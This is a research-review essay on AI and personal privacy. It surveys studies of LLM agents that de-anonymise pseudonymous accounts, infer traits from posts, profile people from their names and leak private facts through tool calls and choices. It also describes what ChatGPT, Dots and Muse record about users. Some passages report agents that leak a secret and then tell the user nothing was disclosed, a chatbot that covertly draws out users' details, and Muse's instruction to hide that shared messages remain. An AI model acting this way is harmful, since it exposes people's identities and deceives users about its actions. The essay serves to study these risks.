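An OpenAI model predicted people's next stops more accurately when it had more days of their movements, even though language models already learn something in training about how people use gyms, offices and supermarkets. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) gave the model the movements of 1,000 Shenzhen residents up to 2 p.m. on a Monday. For each person, it ranked 100 places, one of which was the actual next stop. With only that day's movements, the model ranked the right place first for 5.6% of people, compared with 1% for random guessing. Adding one earlier day raised this to 7.1%, two days to 10.7% and six days to 18.5%.

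A simple rule that ranked places by how often and how recently the person had visited them did much better, at 33%. For the 45% of people who went somewhere new, the model was right only 0.4% of the time. Adding age, gender, occupation and income did not detectably improve accuracy. The model did respond to these details, though, since replacing them with another person's details made it less accurate.

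These percentages depend heavily on which places are on the list. The 99 wrong answers were all close to the person. When the researchers replaced them with popular places from across the city, accuracy among 300 of the residents rose from 21.7% to 64.3%, and the model did better than the simple rule. Most people's next stop was nearby, so many of the answers could be guessed from distance alone. An assistant predicting Hanna's next stop would have no such list unless it made one.

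A better use of the model may be to let it decide which evidence to check. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a system, AgentMob, in *Towards Efficient and Evidence-grounded Mobility Prediction with LLM-Driven Agents*. If a person has a clear usual place for that weekday and hour, AgentMob returns it immediately. Otherwise a language model, GPT-5.4 in the best version, consults tools that summarise recent movements, past habits and distances. The researchers compared it with two neural networks that they had trained on each dataset:

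| Dataset | Steps in which people stayed put | AgentMob correct | Better trained network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 100 most active users | 71.4% | 71.4% | 73.0% |
| Undisclosed region, 100 most active users | 25.3% | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| Shanghai, 200 users, eight days | 10.0% | 33.5% | 22.0% |

If the Tokyo test cases had the same mix as the dataset as a whole, always guessing "same place" would have scored about 71% there too. In the other two datasets, where people usually moved, AgentMob was right about a third of the time. Its clearest advantage was in Shanghai, which had only about 25 records per person. It was right for 67 of the 200 people, compared with 44 for the better network, so the language model seems to help when there is little history.

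Other researchers have tried to reduce the need for data from a particular city. The survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) notes that next-place predictors transfer poorly between cities when they choose from a fixed list of place codes. *MoveFM-R* (2025) combines a language model with a mobility foundation model, which learns general patterns from many people's movements. The researchers trained it on three of four cities and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested it on each city. In three of the four tests it beat DeepMove, an older network that had the test city's full data. This approach replaces other people's records from Hanna's city, but it still needs her own.

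Accuracy can still be low in absolute terms, particularly for check-ins, the visits people choose to post. In the tests for *TraXion* (2026), another mobility model, an earlier language-model method had the right place among its top ten guesses only 5–8% of the time. TraXion did so about four to six times as often.

More history does not always make predictions more accurate. In *Beyond Long-Tail POIs* (2026), the strongest competing method became less accurate on all three datasets when it used a person's whole history instead of just the last check-in. *SHARP* (2026) describes a system that instead keeps a summary of a person's routines, recent changes and visit statistics, and updates it as new check-ins arrive. An AI assistant's user model could hold a similar summary.

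A few location points can therefore identify Hanna well before they reveal her routine, because sightings in different places include no repeated visits from which to learn a habit. Even six days were too few for the Shenzhen model to learn a weekly pattern, because none of them was a Monday. Hanna's Thursday appointment would take several weeks to show up in her phone's location data, but her assistant can read it in her calendar on the first day. Cuttone and colleagues suggested in 2016 that predicting someone's next place well might require calendars, emails and class schedules, which none of the predictors described here had.

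### Predicting someone from other people's records

An observer may also have no history for the person. Chen, Kelty and colleagues used check-ins from three online services and phone records from Rio de Janeiro to examine how far other people's records could replace that history. They adapted the Lempel–Ziv estimator to compare two people by measuring how long a run of one person's places must be before it no longer appears in the other's earlier record. Long matches mean the second person's record contains a lot of information about the first person's movements.

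In data from one of the services, Weeplaces, people's own histories could predict their next check-in with at most 47% accuracy on average. The most informative type of contact was the friend who most often checked in at the same places, whose record gave a median limit of 17%. The records of three strangers who often checked in at the same places within the same hour gave a limit of 20%. Chen, Kelty and colleagues extrapolated beyond the ten friends or ten strangers they had measured and estimated limits of 44% for friends and 40% for strangers, which are 94% and 85% of the limit from people's own histories.

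Strangers who visited the same places as a person several hours apart were almost as informative as those who were there at the same time, which suggests that shared places matter more than meetings. A shop or an app that tracks its other customers could therefore hold information about someone who has opted out.

These are theoretical limits, and the researchers did not test an actual predictor. They also used each person's own check-ins to find the friends and strangers whose movements overlapped most with that person's. An observer with no record of Hanna's movements could not do this and would need some other clue to whose days resemble hers, such as her contact list or the name of her school.

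## Language-model agents that put names to pseudonymous accounts

Anyone can read a public forum, whereas phone companies and apps keep most location records to themselves. Many forum users post under a pseudonym, which links years of their remarks without revealing who they are. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues reported that AI agents can often identify the person behind such an account for a few dollars.

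### Turning prose into comparable clues

Linking records by computer used to require data in a table. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix records to public reviews on the film site IMDb. Each record listed films, ratings and dates, so a program could count matching entries and give rare films more weight. Phone records are just as easy to compare because they all list masts and hours, and four such points are enough to single out most people.

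Personal details can be inferred from a forum post even though they aren't laid out in columns. Suppose Hanna complains under a pseudonym that her tram was late again and that she still has thirty essays to mark before choir practice. A human reader would gather that she probably teaches, sings and lives in a city with trams. A language model can make similar inferences for thousands of accounts and record them in a form that software can compare with public profiles.

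Lermen and colleagues divide the work into four steps. A model summarises what each person's posts reveal, and software then shortlists the profiles whose summaries are closest in meaning. A model compares the shortlisted profiles in detail and picks the most likely match. Finally, it rates its confidence so that the attacker can discard doubtful matches. The researchers stress that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues, so the main change is that the work now costs less.

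Language models add much less when the data already come in a table. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix test with pools of 1,000 users. They took a few ratings from one user, shifted the dates by up to three weeks and changed about half the scores by a star, then asked a model to find that user's record. With eight ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 99% of the time and the 2008 method 98–99%. With only two, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, the 2008 method 56–60% and Claude 4.5 53%.

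### Names from the open web

Lermen and colleagues knew who the 338 Hacker News users in their test were because all of them had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their public biographies. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and account handles, but kept employers, universities, places and hobbies. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person from the summary, at $1 to $4 per person. This produced the 226 correct names and 90% precision mentioned earlier.

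The agent did less well on Reddit. It correctly named 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice. Many of the career posts discussed software engineering in general terms and had little that pointed to one person once the direct identifiers were removed.

The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some details to hide the scientists' identities. Given the interviews of 33 scientists who had described past research, the agent proposed 11 names. The researchers judged nine to be right and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted the scientists' public profiles. They had no list of correct answers, so a wrong name that fit the transcript would have counted as a success. Scientists are also unusually easy to trace, since a description of a project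 may match a published paper. Ko and colleagues found six identities in the same set of interviews using a different agent, and also checked them by hand.

Ko and colleagues' other tests suggest that results depend heavily on how distinctive the material is. From the AOL search logs, they picked 40 histories with recurring places, jobs or interests, and confirmed ten identities. They also gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked. It correctly named one person by combining hints about place, employer, research topic and career dates. The researchers could check this because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people. Most of the other conversations pointed only to a broad group of candidates. This test is the closest to Hanna's situation, but it is too small to give a success rate, especially as nobody knows how many people wrote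 the 30 conversations.

An agent may also link records without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models two tables of ten invented people each, with only one person in both, and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 46 of 60 cases (77%) and GPT-5 in 8 (13%). When the models were told to protect privacy, these rates fell to 7% and zero, but both models did the requested analysis slightly less reliably.

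### Matching one account among 89,000

In their largest cross-platform test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Someone who knows a person's name and wants to find what they write under a pseudonym faces the same task. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of guesses were right, their method found 45.1% of the accounts. Their version of the Netflix method, which reduced each person to a checklist of 332 attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

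Most of the improvement came from comparing shortlisted profiles in detail. Without that step, recall at 99% precision was 4.4%. Letting the model reason for longer raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1%, so stronger models will probably do better.

The 45.1% figure is imprecise. It corresponds to about 445 correct names and only four or five wrong ones, so a few confident mistakes can move the threshold a long way. In the same paper's analysis of pool size, recall at 99% precision was 33.0% with all 89,000 accounts. The lead over the older method is far too large for this imprecision to matter much, but that method was designed for film ratings and the checklist suited it poorly.

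A second test suited the older method better. The researchers took 9,781 people who discussed films in several Reddit communities and split each person's posts into two profiles, one for the largest community and one for the others. Both methods began with the same film titles, dates and estimated ratings. At 99% precision, the language-model method matched 2.8% of the profiles and the older method matched none. Success depended strongly on how many films the two profiles had in common. At 90% precision, the language-model method matched 3.1% of people whose profiles shared just one film and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

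Longer histories made matching easier. In another Reddit test, the researchers split people's comments by date, with a one-year gap and at least 100 comments on each side. They linked 67.3% of the earlier halves to the right later half, from a pool of 10,000, at 90% precision.

These methods rely mainly on what people write about, but writing style can also identify someone. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, used a language model to find texts by the same author among tens of thousands of anonymised reviews. They report accuracy "well above chance". With so many candidates, chance is far below 1%, so the method could beat it by a wide margin and still fail most of the time.

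### Would ordinary users be as easy to name?

The results for the 338 Hacker News profiles probably don't carry over to most pseudonymous accounts, which Lermen and colleagues say are much harder to identify. People who link their account to their real name have little reason to watch what they write, and removing the link afterwards does not remove the employer, university and conference talk they mentioned. Splitting one person's posts in two avoids this problem, but the two halves are probably more alike than an official account and a secret one.

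The researchers therefore expect recall to be lower among ordinary users, but they expect the measured false-positive rate, the share of accounts to which the attacker gives a wrong name, to apply better to them. Someone who reveals less gives the attacker less evidence, and a well-calibrated attacker should then decline to guess, which lowers recall without adding wrong names.

This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that precision stays high. Suppose an attacker names 450 of 1,000 people correctly and 5 wrongly, so precision is 99%. If users are more guarded and the attacker names only 45 correctly but still gets 5 wrong, precision falls to 90%. The rate of wrong names also varied in the researchers' tests with the web-searching agent. It was 7% for the Hacker News users, 20% for the Reddit academics and 3% for the career posters, although the two Reddit groups were very small.

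A larger pool of candidates makes the task harder, but only gradually. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to their measurements, in which N is the number of candidates:

recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

Each tenfold increase in candidates therefore lowers the result by about nine percentage points. Extending the line gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but nobody has tested pools that large.

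Precision also drops when many accounts have no match in the pool, as the earlier example with 1,000 people showed. Let π be the share of accounts that do have a match. If the attacker names a share R of these correctly and a share W wrongly, and also names a share F of the accounts that have no match, then

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Lermen and colleagues used this formula to calculate that their method would still identify 9% of matchable people at 90% precision if only 1 account in 10,000 had a match.

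The test was too small to support that calculation. A million such accounts would include 100 with a match, and the attacker would correctly name nine of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could wrongly name only one of the other 999,900. The test included 5,000 accounts without a match, so the smallest nonzero error rate it could detect was 1 in 5,000, or 200 per million. The measured rate must therefore have been zero, but zero errors in 5,000 attempts are still compatible with a true rate of about 600 per million. At that rate, the attacker would name nine accounts correctly and about 600 wrongly. The method clearly works when a match is likely, but its reliability when matches are very rare is unknown.

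### Inferring traits from text

Inferring personal attributes from someone's posts is useful even if it doesn't reveal their name. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) began the systematic study of this kind of inference with language models. In one example, GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne from a comment about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre common there.

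Researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and labelled eight traits by hand wherever they could. GPT-4's first guesses matched 85.5% of the labels. Agreement was highest for sex, at 97.8%, and lowest for income, at 62.5%. Agreement was 86.2% for location, which the model had to name freely instead of choosing from a list. They estimate that the model did the work at a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times as fast.

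The 85.5% covers only labels of which the researchers were at least "quite certain". There were 1,066 of these, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 people with eight traits each, so the figure is not the share of a stranger's traits that a model can discover. The researchers also chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details. And because they took the labels from the posts themselves, they tested whether GPT-4 could infer traits as well as a careful human could, which is not quite the same as testing whether those inferences were true.

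A chatbot can also ask questions that draw out personal information, so an assistant that talks to a user every day would not be limited to the traces the user happens to leave. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made pleasant conversation with the hidden aim of learning a user's location, age and sex. It guessed correctly 59.2% of the time, even though the simulated users were told not to reveal these facts. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, so real people might reveal more or less.

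Later systems automate more of the work. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of four agents that collect a person's posts, extract traits and resolve contradictions, without a fixed list of traits to look for. On Twitter posts with names and places masked, 82–91% of the inferred traits were correct, depending on the model and the group of users. Each profile cost $0.59 and took about 30 seconds, compared with roughly an hour for a human. The researchers themselves checked the profiles of academics and doctoral students against public web pages, but for celebrities they had GPT-4 mark the answers from its own knowledge.

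Putting names to these profiles was harder. Du and colleagues took the ten most identifiable of their 250 Reddit users and searched LinkedIn for people with the same traits. This left fewer than five candidates for each user, but only one user had a single candidate.

Using more agents does not necessarily improve the guesses. Du and colleagues found that their four-agent system beat the simpler method of Staab and colleagues, which gives a model all the text at once. But when *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using the newer GPT-4o, they scored almost the same on synthetic users, at 88.3% and 88.7%. On real Reddit users with long histories, the four-agent system finished only 144 of 208 profiles.

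Khan and colleagues' own system correctly inferred 84.6% of ages and sexes for the same 208 people, and it lists the posts behind each guess. These typically made up about 3% of a person's history, or roughly a dozen posts for an average user. A model given only those posts could infer the trait 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. But in a test on 30 users, deleting the listed posts left 73.3% of the correct guesses intact, because other posts contained similar hints. A user who wanted to hide a trait would therefore have to find and rewrite more than the posts that obviously reveal it.

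### How much text the methods needed

The traces in these studies range from two film ratings to the length of a short novel:

| Study | Material per person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues, Netflix | two inexact film ratings | 79% matched among 1,000 people |
| Staab and colleagues, Reddit | about 11 comments on average, mostly under 4,000 characters in total | 85.5% of labelled traits |
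| Du and colleagues, synthetic users | 26 posts, about 500 words | 76–95% with GPT-4, depending on the trait |
| Du and colleagues, Twitter | 123 posts, about 2,600 words | 82–91% of inferred traits |
| Lermen and colleagues, Reddit split by date | at least 100 comments on each side | 67.3% linked at 90% precision |
| Khan and colleagues, Reddit | about 450 comments | 84.6% of ages and sexes |
| Du and colleagues, Reddit | 857 posts, about 36,000 words | 86 inferred traits per person, with no independent record to check them against |

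A handful of comments can therefore reveal a trait, if the writer happens to mention something telling. Most successful links between prose accounts relied on much more text. Even when a dozen posts were enough to infer someone's age, the system had to search hundreds of posts to find them. Du and colleagues note that their method works less well on people who post little, and they chose some of the most active users on Reddit.

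### From a name to a person's habits

Once an attacker has a name, a detailed profile costs little more. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only the full names and employers or universities of 30 consenting computer scientists. The most accurate version of the agent found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, in 21 minutes and for less than $3. Human experts found about 15 facts in 18 minutes, all correct.

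The researchers then repeated the test with 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds. The agent found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. Half of the participants across the study were scholars, who have a lot of information about them online because of their work, so Chen and colleagues think their results are probably an upper limit.

Some of these facts were habits that no single source contained. One volunteer had posted about cafés near work in one city and, at weekends, about places in another. The agent used the times and locations of the posts to work out the volunteer's weekly commute and where the family home was, and it estimated their wealth from the restaurants they visited. The volunteer confirmed all of this was accurate.

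Chen and colleagues also had a model write job suggestions, product recommendations and headlines for each volunteer, with and without the profile. In blind comparisons, the volunteers preferred the profile-based versions 87–90% of the time. They were choosing what looked attractive or persuasive, but the researchers did not test whether anyone would apply for the job or buy the product.

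## What consumer assistants record about their users

Chen and colleagues' profiling agent had to gather its facts from the public web. The company behind an AI assistant receives similar material directly from the user, usually through a named account. Cox (2026) reports in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that ChatGPT had a billion monthly users by October 2026.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, lists what the company collects from people who have ChatGPT for personal use. OpenAI holds their names, contact details, dates of birth and payment records, along with everything they type, say or upload and any data from services they connect. It logs when they use ChatGPT and what device and features they use. A user's internet address gives OpenAI a rough location, and users can choose to share their exact GPS position. Anyone who connects their phone's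 address book also uploads details of other people, some of whom may never have used ChatGPT.

### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT's user model is a feature called Memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from late October 2026, Memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. An older version keeps a list of separate items, which ChatGPT saves either at the user's request or unprompted. The newer version continually updates a broader summary. What ChatGPT can use from past chats has no separate storage limit.

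Users can read and correct the summary, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources behind a personalised answer, but that list can also be incomplete. Hanna could therefore get answers that take her tablets into account even if the summary doesn't mention them.

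Deleting a fact can take several steps. Suppose ChatGPT has saved a memory that Hanna takes a certain tablet. Deleting either the memory or the chat in which she mentioned the tablet leaves the other in place. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up the tablet less often but erases nothing. Turning Memory off leaves her past chats in place, so ChatGPT may derive the same fact again if she turns Memory back on.

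ChatGPT can sometimes create memories from what a connected app returns, although some sensitive sources prevent this. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that disconnecting an app does not delete existing chats, files or memories. If a user disconnected their email, ChatGPT could no longer read new messages, but it might keep information from old ones.

OpenAI's retention periods differ by type of record:

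| Record | How long OpenAI normally keeps it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Saved memories | until the user deletes them, with logs for up to 30 days more |
| Information derived from past chats | up to 30 days after the user turns off the use of chat history |
| Temporary chats, which do not create memories | up to 30 days |
| Filtered summaries of pages visited in Atlas, OpenAI's browser | up to 7 days, during which they can update the browser's memories |
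| Ad history and ad topics | up to 30 days after the user clears them |

OpenAI may keep data longer for legal, security or fraud-prevention reasons. Deletion also does not remove chats that OpenAI has already separated from the user's account and kept to improve its models. Users can prevent this by opting out beforehand. The Atlas summaries exist only for users who turn on the feature, and OpenAI uses filters meant to keep out medical records, financial information and identity numbers.

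In its US policy, OpenAI also states that it does not process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you", which is narrower than a promise not to infer traits. The company routinely infers at least one trait, age, from chat history, partly to avoid showing adverts to minors. *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI's age model considers when people use ChatGPT, how their use changes over time and what general topics they discuss, along with their stated age and the age of the account. A sensitive fact can also enter Memory without any inference if the user mentions it.

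### Dots and Muse

ChatGPT mostly collects what users give it. Newer assistants also work between conversations, which can involve continuing to read a user's mail and accounts. OpenAI launched one such assistant, Dots, on 29 September 2026. The Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes an agent that runs around the clock on its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and learns its user's preferences and way of thinking over time.

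On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to all Plus subscribers, including those in Europe. Its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, includes examples that suggest what records such an agent needs. A dot might catch an unexpected rise in someone's internet bill, which requires knowing what they paid before. It might also notice that a television they bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, which requires a record of the purchase. These examples are promotional, so they show what OpenAI wants the product to do, not how reliably it does it.

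Meta's agent, Muse, is the better-documented case, because users can open many of its internal files. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that Meta launched it on 8 September 2026 for adults only. Muse can read a person's email and Instagram account, among other services. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that each user's agent has its own computer in the cloud, which also stores the data and login credentials for connected services. A second program, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet, which may limit what outsiders receive but does not restrict what Muse records about its user.

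A TIME reporter examined the internal instructions of Muse, Meta's AI agent, which had 4 million users at the time, for *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (6 October 2026). Every hour, Muse updates files on each user and on the people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails. The files cover how people met, what they have in common, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in a social group. Someone who emails a Muse user could therefore end up in such a file without ever having used Muse. The instructions also direct Muse to infer goals that users "have not said out loud". A Meta spokesperson did not dispute these findings.

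Muse also keeps notes on what gets a response from the user. One example in the instructions is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." None of the location or forum studies had this kind of data. Muse can record what Hanna did after it sent her a reminder, which is more useful to someone trying to influence her than phone records of where she goes.

If Hanna renews her library books after a 10 p.m. reminder from Muse, that doesn't show the reminder worked, because she may have been about to renew them anyway. TIME does not report that Muse checks this by withholding reminders at random. The instructions show that Meta designed Muse to learn which nudges work, but not whether its notes are right or how much the nudges change what people do. Reminders can also be entirely in the user's interest.

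TIME found that Muse's agents pass on insights from individual users, such as when nudges are most persuasive, to improve the product as a whole, after removing names and other identifying details. Removing these details protects the users the insights came from, but doesn't make the insights less useful for influencing others. What Muse learns from millions of people could therefore help it influence someone whose own record is still short.

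Users can export their Muse files and ask the agent to forget things. The message in which the user first shared the information may remain, and Muse is instructed not to point this out. Deleting a ChatGPT memory may also leave the original chat in place, but OpenAI explains this on a public help page.

### What feeds advertising

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to other countries. They appear below answers for people on the Free plan and on Go, a basic paid plan, but not for Plus and Pro subscribers or business customers. Dots is available only on those ad-free plans, so the OpenAI users with the most detailed records don't see adverts.

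The system always uses the current chat to choose an advert. If ad personalisation is switched on, it can also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier adverts. Users can switch off personalisation, exclude past chats and memory, or turn off adverts altogether and accept fewer messages and features. OpenAI does not place adverts near conversations about health, mental health or politics, so Hanna's question about tablets and grapefruit should not have one below it. That rule governs where adverts appear, not which earlier chats may influence the choice of advert.

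The rules are stricter where Hanna lives. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the terms that OpenAI added to its EU privacy policy in late August. OpenAI needs the user's consent to show personalised adverts, which would draw on earlier chats. It can show generic adverts without consent, using only the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device. In late October, OpenAI's help page still listed personalised adverts as not initially available in the European Economic Area, which includes Austria. On a free account, Hanna might therefore see a hotel advert below her question about trains to Vienna, but it would not be based on her earlier chats.

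OpenAI also states that adverts run on separate systems and do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, the adverts differ from the hidden commission in the earlier example. Advertisers get totals such as views and clicks, but never see chats or memories.

Advertisers can, however, bring their own data. Cox bought two test adverts in ChatGPT and described in plain words the conversations in which they should appear, such as those about privacy. He found that advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI compares with its user accounts. An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matches to target the people on a list; with fewer, it can only exclude them. OpenAI told Cox that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours. The minimum prevents a shop from advertising to Hanna alone by uploading just her email address, but the shop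 could still target her as one of 25,000 customers on its list.

Under its US policy, OpenAI may also receive data from advertisers on what people bought from them, which it uses to measure and improve the effect of adverts. If it withheld an advert from a random group of users, it could use this data to estimate which kinds of people buy because of the advert, much as Athey and colleagues did with the reminders to students.

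Meta applies different rules to different assistants, and someone who moved from one to another could easily miss the change. It told TIME that Muse's data does not go to its advertising system. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* points out that this separation depends on policy, not on how the system works, at least until Meta releases a version in which the company itself cannot see a user's data. Meta had announced that version for later in 2026. For its separate chatbot, the Meta AI app, Meta lists improving its products, "including ads", among the uses of people's data. It sets no fixed retention period for data about their use of the app and decides case by case how long it needs the data.

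### How sparse is an assistant's record?

Daily use of an assistant leaves more than a sparse record. Five requests a day add up to about 1,800 a year, whereas GPT-4 inferred Reddit users' traits from a dozen or so comments. Requests to an assistant can also be more candid than forum posts, because people don't write them for an audience.

The provider rarely needs four data points to single someone out, because it already has an account with their contact details. A provider with a longer record of the same kind could learn at least as much about a person's habits and traits as can be learned from a few points, since it could ignore the rest of the record.

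How much a record reveals depends on its kind as well as its length. If Hanna never shares her GPS position, thousands of chats may give OpenAI only a rough idea of her movements, while a phone company would know far more. Her calendar could fill some of that gap. A long record can also mislead. Hanna may have asked about the tablet for her mother, and a teacher who asks about depression may be preparing a lesson. More text gives a model more chances both to make such mistakes and to correct them.

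A new assistant that has handled only a few requests and has no connected accounts is closer to the sparse case. Connecting an email account can change that on the first day by giving it access to years of receipts, bookings and letters. One product can also have both sparse and dense records of the same user. If Hanna opens a temporary chat in ChatGPT and selects "Unpersonalized", the model answers without using ChatGPT's memories about her, except in rare situations where safety is at stake. But OpenAI's servers may still hold every ordinary chat she hasn't deleted.

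## What outsiders can infer from an assistant's tool calls and choices

The company behind an assistant holds most of what its user has typed, but the services the assistant deals with see only fragments. The railway sees a date and two stations, and a restaurant sees the time of Hanna's booking and that she avoids shellfish. Two experiments from 2026 tested how much outsiders could learn from such fragments, one using the content of an agent's tool calls and the other using the choices a personalised agent made.

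### Guessing traits from tool calls

Duan and colleagues built a test set called PrivacyTrace around 1,000 invented users, so they would know the right answers without collecting anyone's private records. Each user has 17 attributes, such as age, citizenship, religion, income and health conditions, in proportions that follow statistics for 26 countries. A language model wrote four tasks to suit each profile, covering travel, health, shopping and career learning. The model also played the user, while an agent carried out the tasks with real tools on 25 servers. This produced 67,950 tool calls, or about 17 per task.

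An attacking model was then given the calls, but not the conversations, and had to guess all 17 attributes. The calls from one task raised its success rate from 17.97% to 26.25%. The calls from all four tasks, linked to the same user, raised it to 32.77%. Only a global observer, such as a gateway, could link the tasks.

An outsider can infer less from the calls to a single server than from those passing through a gateway, but can still infer something. In a like-for-like comparison, the model scored 17.95% without any calls, 24.24% with one server's calls and 27.33% with the calls to every server used in the task.

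These averages include four exact identifiers: the user's name, email address, phone number and government ID number. Out of 16,000 identifiers, the model got only 34 names and one phone number right. For the other 13 attributes, which someone could plausibly infer, its success rate works out at about 34% with one task's calls and at most 23.5% without them, so the calls added about 11 percentage points.

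Accuracy was highest for citizenship, at 58%, followed by religion and ethnicity at about 50% each and current city at 38%. Some of this accuracy is possible without any traces. China accounts for 27% of the population on which the researchers modelled their users, so always guessing "China" would give the right citizenship for roughly 27% of users.

The model was also poor at telling which of its guesses were right. In a separate test, it could guess only the attributes for which it saw evidence in the calls. It guessed 17% of the attributes and was right about 46% of those. An observer who acted on these guesses would be wrong more often than right about any one person, although an advertiser targeting thousands of people might still find them useful.

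Short traces revealed little. The model scored 20.87% on tasks with one to five calls and 29.26% on those with 21 to 40. The longer traces came from different kinds of task, so the number of calls may not explain the whole difference. However, the cheapest of the four attacking models cost only about one cent per task.

### Requests reveal more than replies

To find out where the information came from, the researchers removed parts of the calls and repeated the test:

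| What the attacking model saw | Attributes guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| No calls | 17.97% |
| Tool names and descriptions, and the order of calls | 14.53% |
| The same, plus the results returned | 24.54% |
| The same, plus the arguments sent, but no results | 27.71% |
| Complete calls | 26.25% |

The arguments of the tool calls revealed the most because they contain the places, dates, products and limits that the agent chose for this user. Results are less specific to the user, since a search for trains from Graz to Vienna might return ten departures, nine of which the user will not take. This may be why the model did slightly worse with the complete calls than with the arguments alone.

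The model did worse when told only which tools the agent used than when told nothing. It may have given too much weight to the choice of tools, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

An assistant can't easily withhold the arguments in its tool calls, since a railway search needs a date and two stations. Duan and colleagues suggest disguising queries, sending less detail and keeping a user's sessions separate, but they did not test any of these. Their results suggest that separating sessions would help only partly, limiting an observer to the 26.25% that a single task allowed rather than the 32.77% that linked tasks allowed.

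The model guessed more attributes from shopping tasks (31.86%) and travel tasks (28.33%) than from health tasks (23.25%) or career learning tasks (21.57%). The servers that revealed the most included those for looking up map coordinates, flights, web pages, the weather and the time. Hanna might give less thought to letting her assistant check the weather than to letting it contact a clinic, even though regular weather requests can show where she lives and when she travels.

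### What the simulated users leave uncertain

The link between traits and tasks may be stronger in PrivacyTrace than in real life, because a language model wrote every task after being given the user's full profile. A model asked to invent a shopping trip for a devout user may make religion more visible than it would be in that person's ordinary shopping. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also simulated the users, ran the agent and made most of the guesses, so its stereotypes could have helped it guess correctly. Three models from other companies scored between 25% and 28% as attackers, which shows that the attacker did not need to be the model that wrote the tasks, though all four may share stereotypes.

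The test could also underestimate the risk, because its largest trace covered only four tasks, whereas a gateway might handle hundreds for a real user.

The low score for identifiers, with 35 correct guesses, shows that exact identifiers are hard to work out from other details, but it doesn't measure how often real tool calls contain them. The researchers had the task-writing model keep personal identifiers out of the tasks, whereas a real agent often has to send a name and email address to book a ticket.

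### When an ordinary choice gives something away

An agent can reveal a fact through its choices without stating it in a message. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to look up their role in a trade union and tells it not to share personal details with other websites. The user then asks it to register them for a community event. The event's website offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or without any organisation. An agent that picks the union reveals the user's membership to the website, even though the website never asked for it. Agents that had read about the user's affiliation chose the matching option in 90.3% of sessions.

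Across 20 scenarios and six language models, agents that had learned a private fact revealed it through their choices in 61.1% of sessions. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent had noted in its memory that it must not share the fact, but it still revealed the fact in more than half of those sessions. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

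An agent's choice can match the private fact by coincidence, so Shahriar and colleagues also ran agents that had not read the fact. The study's websites always offered one option for each possible secret, plus a neutral option that worked equally well. Many real websites don't offer such revealing options, so the 61.1% is not an estimate of how often agents reveal secrets in everyday browsing.

### Why one choice is ambiguous

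In the trade-union example, the website's options almost reveal the secret. Outsiders usually have to infer it from a choice that has several possible explanations. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for agents that deal with other people on a user's behalf. The outsider in the study, who might be a colleague or a service provider, has no access to the user's account. They may make only ordinary requests and may not ask the agent what it remembers.

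Suppose the outsider asks the agent to suggest a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the agent recommends vegetarian places and no steakhouses. The preference may have come from the agent's user model, but the agent might also have picked those restaurants because they are close by, cheap or well reviewed.

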